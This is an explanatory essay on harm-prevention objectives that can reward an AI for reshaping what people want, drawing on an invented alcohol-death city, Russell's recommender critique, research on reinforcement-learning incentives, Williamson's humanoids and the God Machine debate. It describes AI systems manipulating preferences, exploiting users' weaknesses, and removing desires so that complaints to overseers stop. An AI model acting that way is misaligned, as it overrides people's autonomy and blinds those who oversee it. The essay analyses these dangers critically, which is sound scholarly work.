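# Harm prevention objectives that invite an AI to reshape human desires

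## How a request to prevent harm can lead to changing what people want

A harm-prevention objective scores an artificial intelligence (AI) system by how much of a named harm occurs, such as road deaths or overdoses. Such an objective can reward an AI for changing what people want, even though it looks safer than most goals because hardly anyone wants more of the harm. People cause a good deal of harm by doing things they want to do, and an AI can reduce that harm either by stopping them or by changing what they want. An objective that counts only the harm scores both methods the same.

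The problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A preference, or desire, is what a person wants or would choose, as distinct from what they believe. Preference-shaping is any effect of an AI on what people want, intended or not.

### A city with 400 alcohol deaths

Suppose a city of 1,000,000 adults asks an AI to end deaths from alcohol. The city is imaginary and all its numbers are invented. Yearly deaths there follow a simple formula:

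Deaths = adults × share who want to drink heavily × share of those who can get alcohol × yearly death rate among heavy drinkers

1,000,000 × 5% × 80% × 1% = 400

Of the 50,000 adults who want to drink heavily, 40,000 can get the alcohol to do it, and one in a hundred of those 40,000 dies each year.

If the AI halves access, the number of deaths falls to 1,000,000 × 5% × 40% × 1% = 200. If it halves desire, the number falls to 1,000,000 × 2.5% × 80% × 1% = 200. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. Better liver care that halved the death rate would also leave 200 deaths, and so would moving half the adults out of the city. Nobody would accept moving them as a success, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

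An act-restricting intervention makes a harmful act illegal, harder or impossible without trying to change people's desire to do it. For drunkenness, examples include shorter opening hours for bars, a high tax on alcohol and a ban. A motive-changing intervention prevents the act by weakening or replacing the desire, for instance with a drug that dulls craving or a campaign that makes drunkenness seem pathetic.

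Criminologists have long made a similar distinction. *Routine activity theory* (Schaefer, 2021) recounts that theories of crime used to concentrate on propensity, or why some people are more likely to offend than others. From the 1970s, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson drew attention to opportunity. The textbook chapter *Environmental Criminology* summarises their account, in which a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. If any one of these conditions is missing, the crime does not happen, just as setting any factor in the alcohol formula to zero brings deaths to zero.

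The closest match in law and economics is Dau-Schmidt's *An Economic Analysis of the Criminal Law as a Preference-Shaping Policy* (1990). He started from the economist's model, in which people choose whichever available opportunity best satisfies their preferences. On that model, a society that wants different behaviour can shape people's opportunities or their preferences, and he argued that criminal punishment does some of the latter. Trying to change motives is therefore not new, and a single measure can affect both opportunities and preferences. A ban on spirits, for example, restricts the act on the day it takes effect and may, over the years, make heavy drinking shameful. Dau-Schmidt expected society to use punishment to change preferences when the benefits of doing so outweigh the costs. In his account, a political process weighs these by ethical and moral standards, and an AI that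 holds only the alcohol formula has no such process to go through.

### Why an optimiser may settle on desire

An optimiser is a system that searches for the action that scores best. When two actions score the same, small differences in effort or reliability determine which one it chooses. Here, the obvious difference is how much ongoing effort each action needs.

Suppose the inspectors and licence checks needed to halve access cost the city $20 million a year, while a programme that halves desire costs $100 million once. Over 20 years, each prevents 4,000 deaths. Enforcement costs $400 million over that time, or $100,000 per death prevented, compared with $25,000 for the programme. If the city stops paying its inspectors in year ten, deaths return to 400 a year because 50,000 people still want to drink heavily, whereas deaths stay at 200 a year if it closes the programme's office.

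Changing desire could also, in theory, come closer to preventing every death. To get from 200 deaths to none by restricting access alone, the AI has to close every route to alcohol, including home stills and shops in the next town, and the people still looking for a route are the ones who want alcohol most. People who no longer want alcohol don't look for it. The formula treats desire and access as independent, which makes access restrictions look more effective than they would be in a real city, where the people who most want to drink would be the last to stop getting alcohol.

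This all assumes that a desire does not return once the programme has removed it. If a tenth of the programme's effect wore off each year and the city paid in proportion to restore it, the 20-year bill would be $290 million, still below the cost of enforcement. At a loss of about 16% a year, the programme would no longer be cheaper. Each year also brings new adults whose desires the programme has not changed. An optimiser would therefore favour changing the motive with these made-up figures, but it might not with others.

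### Changing a belief and changing a desire

The share of people who want to drink heavily can fall for different reasons. A woman might drink a bottle of wine a night because she thinks it protects her heart. Her doctor shows her the evidence, she stops believing it, and she cuts down. She loses her desire for the wine because it rested on a mistake about how to get a healthy heart, which she still wants. Her neighbour knows the risks and drinks because he loves it, so facts will not change what he wants. A drug that takes the pleasure out of whisky might, and so might months of messages that link its smell with disgust. The formula counts each of these changes as one fewer heavy drinker.

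The difference matters because the woman can check a belief against the evidence and decide for herself whether it is true, but she can't check a love of whisky in the same way. Changing people's beliefs can still be wrong. An AI could sharply cut drinking, without changing anyone's tastes, by spreading a false rumour that the city's spirits contain methanol.

Researchers who study AI influence keep these categories separate for this reason. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists human behaviour, beliefs, preferences and psychological states as separate things a system might benefit from changing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how preferences change as people and AI systems interact, treats belief distortion and manipulation as separate failures. In practice, one kind of change can cause another. For example, a man who comes to believe that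 all his friends have stopped drinking may eventually lose the desire to drink.

### Why satisfied people are no safeguard

Telling the AI to also satisfy people's preferences while it prevents alcohol deaths is an obvious fix, but it makes matters worse in the city. The table shows how many people under each policy would want to drink heavily but be unable to.

| Policy | Want to drink heavily | Do so | Want to but cannot | Deaths per year |
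|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Access halved | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 200 |
| Desire halved | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Access removed | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Desire removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original objective, halving access and halving desire scored the same. With the second instruction added, halving desire scores better because it leaves 5,000 people frustrated, whereas restricting access leaves 30,000. Removing the desire altogether gives a perfect score on both counts. It also stops the complaints, which is a practical worry if a city relies on residents to report when the AI has gone too far. The city would hear from people whose access the AI had restricted, but not from those whose desires it had changed.

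Economists know a version of this problem. Welfare economics often measures how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, which works tolerably well as long as those preferences don't come from the system being assessed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that advanced AI breaks this condition because the optimising system can help produce the preferences it then satisfies. The paper holds that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing, which it ties to commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision.

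That seems right about the city, though it leaves a hard question about which preferences should count. If the AI goes by what residents wanted before it started, a drinker who gladly quit for good reasons still counts as someone whose desire to drink was frustrated. *Constructive Alignment* instead limits how the AI may reach a result, including how far it may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. These limits apply no matter how good the person later judges the result to be.

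### Russell on preferences that are easier to satisfy

The best-known form of the worry in AI research comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and it started with recommender systems, the programs that choose what a social media user sees next. In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that such an algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its reward. A system rewarded for clicks can look for items that the user will click on, or it can change the user so that their clicks are easier to predict. Ashton and Franklin (2022) gave Russell's passage as the origin of their own work on the subject.

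Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states the problem for AI in general: designers need some way to stop a system from gaining by altering what people want so that their wants become "easier to satisfy". A system can close the gap between what people want and what they have by changing either one. Russell's recommender gains from moving people towards wants that are easy to meet, while the AI in the alcohol city gains from moving people away from wants that kill them. The city AI's purpose is far better, but both systems have an incentive to change what people want.

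Russell's own remedy has the same problem. He proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has good reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. But if it can also change people's preferences, they will act on their new preferences, and their behaviour will look like evidence that the machine is doing well. Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences among the open problems for his approach. Quanta Magazine reported his suggestion that machines should learn people's meta-preferences, meaning which ways of changing their preferences they find acceptable.

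YouTube is the usual example of an algorithm changing what people want. Quanta Magazine described complaints that YouTube's algorithm, which aimed to maximise viewing time, recommended increasingly extreme videos, so that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem because they only show what the algorithm recommended. An algorithm that merely selected what already held people's attention would have made the same recommendations.

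### A story from 1947

Fiction explored this problem well before computer science did. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947, is about Underhill, a salesman of clumsy household robots whose town fills up with far better machines called humanoids. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

The humanoids begin by restricting what people do. One stops Underhill for running a red light and tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings, so every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Without threatening him, it explains that its function is to serve people's happiness and security, not to punish them, and that the town will need no police once humanoids supervise everybody completely. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, adds that Underhill's wife may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools, or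 read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

People resent this, and the humanoids then operate on their brains to remove the impulse to rebel. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy them and fails. He comes out of surgery content, with no memory of what he did. Early in the story, according to Writing Atlas' summary of *With Folded Hands*, a humanoid assures Underhill that its kind can make human happiness complete. In the sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), a woman only complains of boredom, and the humanoids give her a drug that wipes her mind and leaves her happy.

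The humanoids must guard people from harm and also make them happy, which is close to the amended instruction in the alcohol city. Their safety restrictions make people unhappy, and they then remove the unhappiness with surgery. Stoddard points out that their directive makes the same basic demands as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Asimov imagined a much happier outcome from those demands. Williamson's story is not evidence about how real machines will behave, and its plot requires the humanoids to have unlimited power and nobody to answer to.

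### Where the problem can arise now

The problem is more likely to arise in training than from someone giving an AI a city to run on the alcohol formula, which nobody has done with a present-day system. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and repeats those that earned a high reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. A system trained to maximise its total reward over time gains by moving the user early on into a state where later rewards are easier to get. This incentive can arise without any engineer intending it. The paper adds that a system with such an incentive will not necessarily act on it, and that much depends on how easily it can influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) is part of a line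 of research that analyses such incentives formally.

A simulation gives some idea of how far a training reward can diverge from what users want. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) models a recommender that picks one video a day out of 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Each simulated user has five preferences and five irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliff-hangers. The chance that the user finishes the video is e^(−a² − b²), where a is the distance between the video and the user's preferences and b is the distance between the video's tricks and the tricks that work on that user.

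In a simulation, a system that knew everything about the user and aimed for full viewings got them about 77% of the time, while one that always chose the video the user would most prefer got them about 46% of the time. The first system left users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3, on a scale where zero is the value of whatever else they might have been doing. The simulated users never change, so the first system was exploiting fixed weaknesses, not shaping preferences. The result is still relevant to preference-shaping because the reward measured something other than whether users got what they wanted, and the better-informed system exploited that difference.

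The problem arises for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, when an operator gives them a metric to improve. A hospital might tell an agent to reduce readmissions for alcohol poisoning and let it write to former patients every day. Appointment reminders would help, but so might messages that play on a patient's shame until he can no longer stand the thought of a drink, and the number of readmissions falls either way. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes a subtler version, in which an AI delegate pursues a person's stated objective while gradually reducing the person's ability to revise it.

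A language model that receives the city's request in ordinary words is better placed to understand it than an optimiser that has only the formula. Its training text contains plenty of evidence about what people mean by such requests, and it can tell that someone who asks for an end to alcohol deaths is not asking for brain surgery on 50,000 residents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about the fear that capable agents will resist being switched off. It argues that defending this fear may require assuming that the agents are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. The crude version of the alcohol case seems to need the same assumption.

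A model can understand a request perfectly and still have learned in training to do whatever scores well. The intent behind the request also may not settle how far the model should go in changing what people want. A mayor who asks for fewer alcohol deaths would probably be delighted if fewer people wanted to drink heavily, and health departments pay for advertising with that aim. A model that reads the mayor correctly will not use surgery to change people's desires, but it still has to decide how much pressure a campaign may put on them.

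## The view that AI should block harmful acts and leave desires alone

One answer to the mayor is that the AI may restrict what people do and tell them the facts, but should put no pressure on their desires, which are their own business. This view has a long history in liberal philosophy, criminal law and human rights law, and most of the arguments for it were first made about governments.

### Mill's harm principle

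The English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859), which allows society to use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Mill held that society should leave people free in thought, feeling and taste, because he thought these mainly concern the person who has them.

Mill's harm principle would restrict the AI more than most supporters of act restriction want. The 400 people who die each year in the imaginary city are the drinkers themselves, and Mill opposed the prohibition laws that American states passed in the 1850s. An AI that followed him strictly would stop drunk people from driving or hitting their families, but it would not interfere with a man whose drinking harmed only himself. Using taxes and closing hours to save that man would go further than Mill did.

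The harm principle by itself also gives no reason to prefer restricting acts over changing motives. If a man wants to beat his wife, removing the desire would prevent harm to someone else, which is the purpose for which Mill accepts interference. Defenders of the view therefore need a separate reason for leaving his desire alone.

### Why criminal law punishes acts and not wishes

Criminal lawyers have a maxim that the state must never punish people for mere thoughts, including desires and intentions they have not acted on. The usual explanation is that thoughts do no harm. Mendlow (2018), in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, rejects this explanation because a settled intention to kill, in someone who has the means, can be as dangerous as reckless driving or keeping volatile explosives, which the state does punish. Jordan Wallace-Wolf, in an abstract on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy,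 also finds the maxim puzzling because it covers intentions, which aim at action, as well as beliefs, which do not.

Mendlow's own explanation starts from a right of mental integrity, which is a right to be free from direct and forcible manipulation of one's mind. He adds what he calls the Enforceability Constraint, under which the state may punish a type of wrongdoing only if it may, in principle, use force to stop it. Police may take illegal cigarettes out of a seller's hand, so the state may punish the sale. But the state may not drug a man to make him drop a criminal intention, so it may not punish him for the intention.

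Mendlow's list of what the government may still do to this man would serve quite well as instructions for an act-restricting AI. Officials may question him, try to talk him out of his plan, follow him and stand ready to stop him. They may not force mind-altering drugs on him or hypnotise him against his will with light and sound. The hypnosis example is relevant to AI because Mendlow thinks it would wrong the man even though nobody touches his body. The right Mendlow defends has exceptions, since he allows that the government may sometimes disrupt a mental state for reasons more urgent than its wrongness.

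### Freedom of thought in human rights law

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United Nations adopted in 1966, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may limit how people manifest a religion or belief, for instance to protect public safety or health, but they may not limit freedom of thought at all. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on AI from a European human rights office, explains that states cannot suspend this freedom even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Lawyers call this protected inner life the *forum internum*. Supporters of act restriction want AI systems to observe the same division between inner life and outward conduct.

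*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, is the fullest account of the right within the UN. Shaheed proposes that the right protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, from being punished for them and from having them impermissibly altered, and that states should also provide conditions in which people can think freely. Alteration may be impermissible if it works through coercion, manipulation or direct changes to the brain without free and informed consent, but ordinary persuasion is allowed. Shaheed adds that influence that undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought "even if the desired result is a commonly held good", so an AI could not defend a hidden campaign against drinking by pointing to the lives it saved.

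It is less clear that Article 18 covers a craving for whisky. Shaheed reports that the legal scholar Nita Farahany distinguishes thought from "lower" products of the mind such as emotions, inclinations and preferences, while other experts reject the distinction. If Farahany is right, the absolute protection may not extend to the craving the AI would change. Courts have done little to settle this. According to Shaheed, the UN Human Rights Committee had not considered freedom of thought, with one possible exception, even when claimants alleged a violation of it.

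Absolute protection of the mind was also easier to promise when nobody could do much to violate it. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) opens with US Supreme Court justice Frank Murphy's 1942 statement that government was powerless to control the inward workings of the mind. Now that technology has made this doubtful, some lawyers are interpreting "absolute" less strictly. Rollnert-Liern (2026), writing about devices that read or alter brain activity, treats absolute protection as a presumption that interventions are illegitimate, which a strong enough justification could rebut.

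Scholars who apply the right to AI mostly want to widen it. Rinaldi (2026), in *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, argues that the European Convention on Human Rights should protect the process by which people form beliefs, because in practice it has protected only settled religious and philosophical beliefs. Teo (2024), in *How to think about freedom of thought (and opinion)*, would judge manipulation by objective standards, without requiring proof that it affected a particular person. This approach would help in the city, where a resident who no longer wants to drink alcohol could hardly prove that the AI's messages were the cause.

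A wider right needs a threshold, or every advertisement would violate it. The book chapter *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference* (2025) proposes one based on whether the influence or its source was hidden, whether the target was vulnerable or had less power or information, how important the affected thoughts were, and how often and for how long the influence occurred. A poster about hangovers would easily be acceptable under this test, but months of disguised personal messages to recovering drinkers probably would not.

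### Why people can reverse a ban more easily

The practical argument for restricting acts starts with the possibility of a mistake. The AI may be wrong about what causes the deaths, or the city may have cared too much about them and too little about the pleasure of drinking. Someone then has to notice the mistake, object and get the policy reversed.

A ban leaves people able to notice it and oppose it. If a council bans alcohol sales, a man who finds the off-licence shut knows that something has stopped him, and he can find out who made the rule. He can break it openly and accept the fine, which shows his neighbours how much he minds. He can argue against the ban and join others who want to buy alcohol. If the council repeals it, he can buy whisky the next day and enjoy it as much as before. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, and in December 1933 enough people still wanted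 legal drink to amend the Constitution and repeal the ban.

Now suppose the AI has removed the man's desire instead. He walks past the off-licence without feeling that anything is missing, and there is no rule for him to break. He has little reason to campaign against the policy, and if the council cancels the programme, he still won't want whisky. When the city asks residents whether the policy was a good idea, he judges it after it has changed what he wants.

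The difference would matter if, for example, doctors found a pill five years later that made heavy drinking harmless. The city could lift its ban, and 50,000 people could enjoy drinking heavily again. If it had removed their desire instead, none of them would ask to. Mill thought human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct their errors through discussion and experience. Changing desires may take away the experience that would have shown the error.

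This is the best argument for the view, but it supports visible and reversible measures, which only partly overlap with restrictions on acts. A person who no longer wants to drink can still resent how the AI brought that about, and relatives or moderate drinkers can object too. A programme to reduce people's desire to drink would keep some of the advantages of a ban if the city announced it in advance.

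Nobody can break a rule in protest if an AI makes breaking it impossible. The bioethicist John Harris defends a "freedom to fall", meaning the freedom to choose and carry out wrong acts, and he criticises proposals to make the unacceptable "undoable". In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) sets out Harris's position alongside the republican idea of freedom, under which a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes. An AI that could enforce any ban it liked would have that kind of power over residents even if it banned only alcohol and they never drank. The argument that people can repeal a ban therefore works only if they can disobey the rules, even if they face a penalty, and can control whoever enforces them.

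### What the AI would do in the city

An AI that held this view would try to limit access to alcohol and lower the death rate from drinking. It might propose fewer licences, shorter opening hours, a higher tax and car ignitions that lock when the driver has been drinking. It could also improve liver care, which restricts nobody, and publish accurate figures on the risks. It would put each restriction to the council with a reason and an expiry date. It would refuse to put a craving suppressant in the water supply or run a hidden campaign that links drink with disgust.

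A rule never to touch desires would make an AI turn away a drinker who asks for help with her craving. Dore-Horgan and Douglas (2026) argue in *Thinking What We Want* that people plausibly have a moral right to acquire control over their own thoughts, though not in every case where they would use that control to breach their duties. A sensible version of the view would let the AI direct her to a clinic that prescribes a drug to suppress the craving, because she is changing her own desire with the AI's help.

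If the AI in this invented city halved desire as well as access, deaths would fall to 1,000,000 × 2.5% × 40% × 1% = 100 a year instead of 200. Leaving desire alone therefore means 100 more deaths a year, unless the AI halves access again.

### Bans change desires too

Critics can reply that no policy leaves desires alone. Dau-Schmidt argued that criminal punishment shapes preferences. Pugh cites Aristotle's much older views that virtue of character comes from habit and that people deliberately choose only among things they think are in their power. Someone who can't buy spirits stops considering them, and children who grow up in a city without bars may never learn to want one. Over 20 years, a ban might change more desires than a campaign against drinking would.

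The usual reply distinguishes a measure's purpose from its side effects. Mendlow describes a version of this distinction in US constitutional law. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on simulated child pornography. The government had argued that such images whet the appetites of paedophiles, but the Court held that the government could not base a law on the desirability of controlling private thoughts. The Court had earlier allowed a ban on pornography made with real children because the justification for that ban was the harm to those children. By the same reasoning, the city may close bars at ten to stop people drinking, even if heavy drinking slowly becomes shameful as a result, but it may not close them in order to make drinking shameful.

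Lawyers find it hard to hold the line between punishing acts and punishing thoughts. In a later essay, *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020), Mendlow argues that the criminal law may already punish thought regularly, and he takes seriously the complaint that some hate crime and terrorism laws punish people's intentions under cover of punishing their conduct. An optimiser has even less reason to leave desires alone. If its score includes every death prevented, then among bans that work equally well today, the one that reduces desire fastest will score highest. Its designers would have to exclude the deaths prevented by that loss of desire. If a ban prevented 200 deaths a year by blocking access and another 50 once desire had faded, the AI would get credit for 200.

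Small influences on mood raise a further difficulty. Pugh describes a naval detention unit that painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink, after studies suggested that the colour reduced aggression, and recorded fewer violent confrontations. Whether or not the paint was responsible, few people would call pink walls an assault on freedom of thought, even though the prisoners had no say in the colour and were not being reasoned with. Pugh concludes that opponents of altering people's motives face a dilemma, because the freedom they defend must be valuable enough to outweigh serious harm, but not so valuable that painting a cell seriously violates it. A threshold based on an influence's secrecy, importance and duration could resolve the dilemma, but only by accepting that an AI may affect desires a little.

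### Complete prevention and surveillance

The more serious objection is that preventing every death would require intrusive monitoring of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the AI bans alcohol in a city of one million, and 2,000 people go on drinking heavily in secret, of whom 20 die each year. To find them, it monitors every home with a detector that catches 99% of secret drinkers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,980 drinkers and 9,980 other people, so about five out of every six people it investigates are innocent. If it cuts the number of secret drinkers to 200, with two deaths a year, about 98% of the people it flags will be innocent. It will still be monitoring every home and flagging about 10,000 innocent people, with only two deaths a year left to prevent.

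Surveillance on that scale would also damage the inner freedom that the view is meant to protect. The Conversation's *Freedom of thought is being threatened* reports that after Edward Snowden revealed mass US internet surveillance in 2013, searches for terms that might have got Americans into trouble, such as "nuclear" and "organized crime", fell by 10%. People who are afraid to look things up have less information to think with, though the fall in searches does not prove that people thought less about these subjects. Shaheed also records a growing view that a search history is itself part of a person's thinking.

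The AI could avoid watching everyone by confining those most likely to drink. Pugh points out that prison already takes away the freedom to act wrongly, and that some countries keep people detained after their sentences end because they might offend again. Confinement on these grounds would leave a heavy drinker's desire for whisky intact, but he could reasonably question whether it respects him.

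Supporters of act restriction can answer that the problem is the word "end" in the objective. An AI asked to reduce alcohol deaths, within a fixed limit on searches and detention, has no reason to put a detector in every kitchen to prevent the last two deaths. This seems right for alcohol, and it would also remove much of the pressure to change desires. The city must then decide how many deaths to accept, and it is harder to accept 20 murders than 20 deaths among people who chose to drink.

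## The view that desires behind grave harms may be changed

Some philosophers would not accept the 20 murders. They think a wish to kill or torture deserves no special protection, so it is permissible to change the wish if doing so would save the victim. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) defend an ambitious version of this view. They call for moral enhancement, the improvement of people's moral motives, and want drugs and genetic changes to help where upbringing and education fall short. Their proposals concern medicine, but their best-known example is a computer that prevents atrocities by altering people's minds.

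### Why better motives might be needed

Persson and Savulescu's argument starts from how easy it is to do harm. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today and kill several people, but most drivers will never have the chance to save that many, because a rescuer needs a threat that he happens to be able to stop. They compare a human life to a house of cards because it depends on many conditions and ends if any one of them is removed. They expect that this century perhaps millions of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth, for instance with engineered viruses. Yet human morality evolved in small groups whose members could do only local damage.

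Persson and Savulescu think better information will not solve this, because people often know what is right and fail to do it. A man can be convinced that racism is false and still recoil from foreigners. Moral teachers have worked on this weakness since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, but people have improved far more slowly than technology. Persson and Savulescu consider altruism and a sense of justice the core moral dispositions. Because both dispositions seem to have a biological basis, they hope that biomedical treatment could strengthen them, though they admit that the methods may not be developed in time.

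Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, called the claim about harm absurd. In 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board within moments. Persson and Savulescu answered that opportunities to save so many people are rare, which seems right. But their argument is about opportunity, so it supports locking up dangerous viruses at least as well as it supports changing desires. It also requires a treatment that reaches everyone, because if a single fanatic can kill millions, making most people kinder doesn't remove the danger. Harris adds that better motives would not stop a disaster caused by incompetence.

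### A computer that changes murderers' minds

In *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson proposed the God Machine, an imaginary computer that monitors every human mind and can alter a mental state within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. Persson and Savulescu defended it against Harris in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016). Pastwa, in *The God Machine*, describes the technology they imagined, in which genetically modified neurons emit light signals that a communication network picks up everywhere.

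When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It does not intervene to stop petty theft or tax evasion. Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself, so the machine may interfere only to prevent something worse.

A harm-prevention objective contains no such limit unless its designers put one in. Suppose they score a murder at −1,000, a theft at −1 and each interference with a mind at −10. The machine gains 990 points by changing a mind to stop a murder but loses 9 by doing so to stop a theft, so it leaves thieves alone. Without the penalty for interference, it would change the thief's mind too, and the alcohol formula from the imaginary city has no such penalty. Persson and Savulescu's own argument, like Mill's harm principle, would not justify changing the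 city's drinkers, because it rests on preventing harm to other people.

When Harris asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the machine, Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly could review it regularly. If people began committing a borderline offence more often, the assembly would have a stronger case for adding it to the acts the machine prevents. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would stay permanently on a black list, and others on a white list. If the members were about to move one of these acts, the machine would interfere with their decision too. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy, and they point to Hitler's rise as proof that voters make mistakes.

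But whoever writes the permanent lists can make mistakes, and nobody could correct those mistakes. The members of the assembly could not tell whether they had left the black list alone because they agreed with it or because the machine had changed their minds. The assembly could therefore supervise the machine only on borderline acts, where mistakes matter least.

### Blocking an act, overriding a decision and altering a desire

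Persson and Savulescu deny that a mechanism of this type is moral enhancement, because it removes the ability to do wrong without improving anyone's motives. If they are right, the God Machine is neither clearly act restriction nor clearly motive change. Suppose a man wants to kill his brother over an inheritance. The police can block the act by taking his gun, but he still wants to kill his brother and may still decide to. The God Machine would leave his hatred in place but change his mind each time he was about to decide on murder. A treatment that cured the hatred would change his standing desire, so he would no longer come close to deciding on murder.

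These interventions are easy to confuse. Pugh discusses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the Ludovico technique, a medical treatment, makes a violent young man, Alex, so nauseous when he starts to form a violent intention that he can't carry it out. A chaplain in the novel complains that Alex has lost his freedom of choice. Pugh thinks the chaplain is wrong, because Alex can still choose violence and has lost only the freedom to act on his choice. Pugh then imagines a revised technique that would take away Alex's freedom of choice by changing his emotions or motives so that he never decides on violence. The two freedoms are connected, since someone who can't form the wish to hit a man has no use for the freedom to hit him.

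The interventions also differ in how many people they affect. Suppose that in a city of one million adults, 10,000 seriously wish someone dead in a given year, and 20 of them would commit a murder. A machine that overrides those 20 decisions has to monitor all one million minds but changes only 20. A programme that treats the standing desire does not need constant monitoring, but because nobody knows in advance which 20 people will act, it has to change all 10,000, including 9,980 who would never have killed anyone.

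### The freedom to fall

Harris takes his objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people can choose the good only if they could have chosen otherwise, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He hopes he would have the courage to put this freedom before his own survival.

The objection that moral enhancement takes away freedom is weak against treatments that improve motives. Most people could not bring themselves to torture a child, and nobody thinks this makes them less free. Persson and Savulescu say that people who had been enhanced would be in the same position, acting for the same reasons as the most moral people do today. They also argue that if people can be free even though prior causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that makes them act well more often takes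 away no freedom. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment can be fully effective, and people remain free to do wrong.

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that his opponents have changed their aim. They first wanted enhancement powerful enough to ensure that nobody would use a weapon of mass destruction, but later wrote of improving motivation. A treatment that leaves people free to do wrong can't guarantee that nobody will use such a weapon. The God Machine can, but those who proposed it say that it isn't moral enhancement. An AI with the objective of ending murder, rather than just making it rarer, would have a reason to prefer the machine.

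Persson and Savulescu also observe that women are on average more altruistic than men and no less free, so a treatment that made men equally altruistic should not make them less free. Pugh describes how critics could resist this argument. On some theories, whether a desire is really a person's own depends on how he came to have it. On these theories, a man whom someone else has engineered to be kind may not be free, even though a woman who grew up just as kind is.

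The God Machine is harder to defend on grounds of freedom, so its inventors, Persson and Savulescu, appeal to the interests of victims. When Harris objected that it would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes, they answered that people could still learn from petty theft. They also quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should come to know good and evil when this requires a child's suffering. Douglas (2011) uses a plainer example in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, arguing that someone who sees one person about to murder another should step in, even though this restricts the murderer's freedom to do evil.

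That seems undeniable, so the freedom to fall can't always outweigh the lives lost to it. But a bystander who steps in usually grabs the man's arm. The example justifies blocking the act, but altering the man's mind needs further justification when grabbing his arm would be enough. The case for the God Machine is stronger when nobody could reach the victim in time.

### Frankfurt's idle mechanism

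Persson and Savulescu also argue that the God Machine would leave most people's choices as free as they are now. They rely on a 1969 article by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *The Principle of Alternate Possibilities as Sufficient but not Necessary* quotes his example in full. In it, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black waits for Jones to make up his mind and will step in only if Jones is about to decide on something else. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems responsible for his decision, because he made it just as he would have if Black had not been there. Frankfurt took this as a counterexample to the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing.

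Under the God Machine, a woman who never comes close to deciding on murder is in Jones's position. The machine monitors her all her life but never intervenes, so Persson and Savulescu think she deserves as much credit for her decency as anyone does today. Similarly, they think a man stays in a room freely if he wants to stay and doesn't know that someone has locked the door.

Harris replies that a man loses something if officials secretly cancel his passport, even if he never tries to travel. He says the same of a seriously ill patient who hoards painkillers in case she wants to end her life. If the God Machine swaps them for sugar pills, she loses something even if she dies without ever trying to take them. Harris adds that John Locke, who first discussed the locked room, thought the man inside stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave.

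Both sides can be right, because Frankfurt's case concerns responsibility and the passport case concerns liberty. Jones can deserve credit for his decision even though he had no alternative, and the traveller can lack an alternative even though he never misses it. Pugh suggests that Harris is also defending the idea that people's decisions should make a difference to what happens in the world. While the God Machine is running, the brother in the inheritance quarrel survives whatever the would-be murderer would have decided without it. Pugh finds this a controversial requirement for moral responsibility, but it explains why an idle machine might bother people who never meant to kill anyone.

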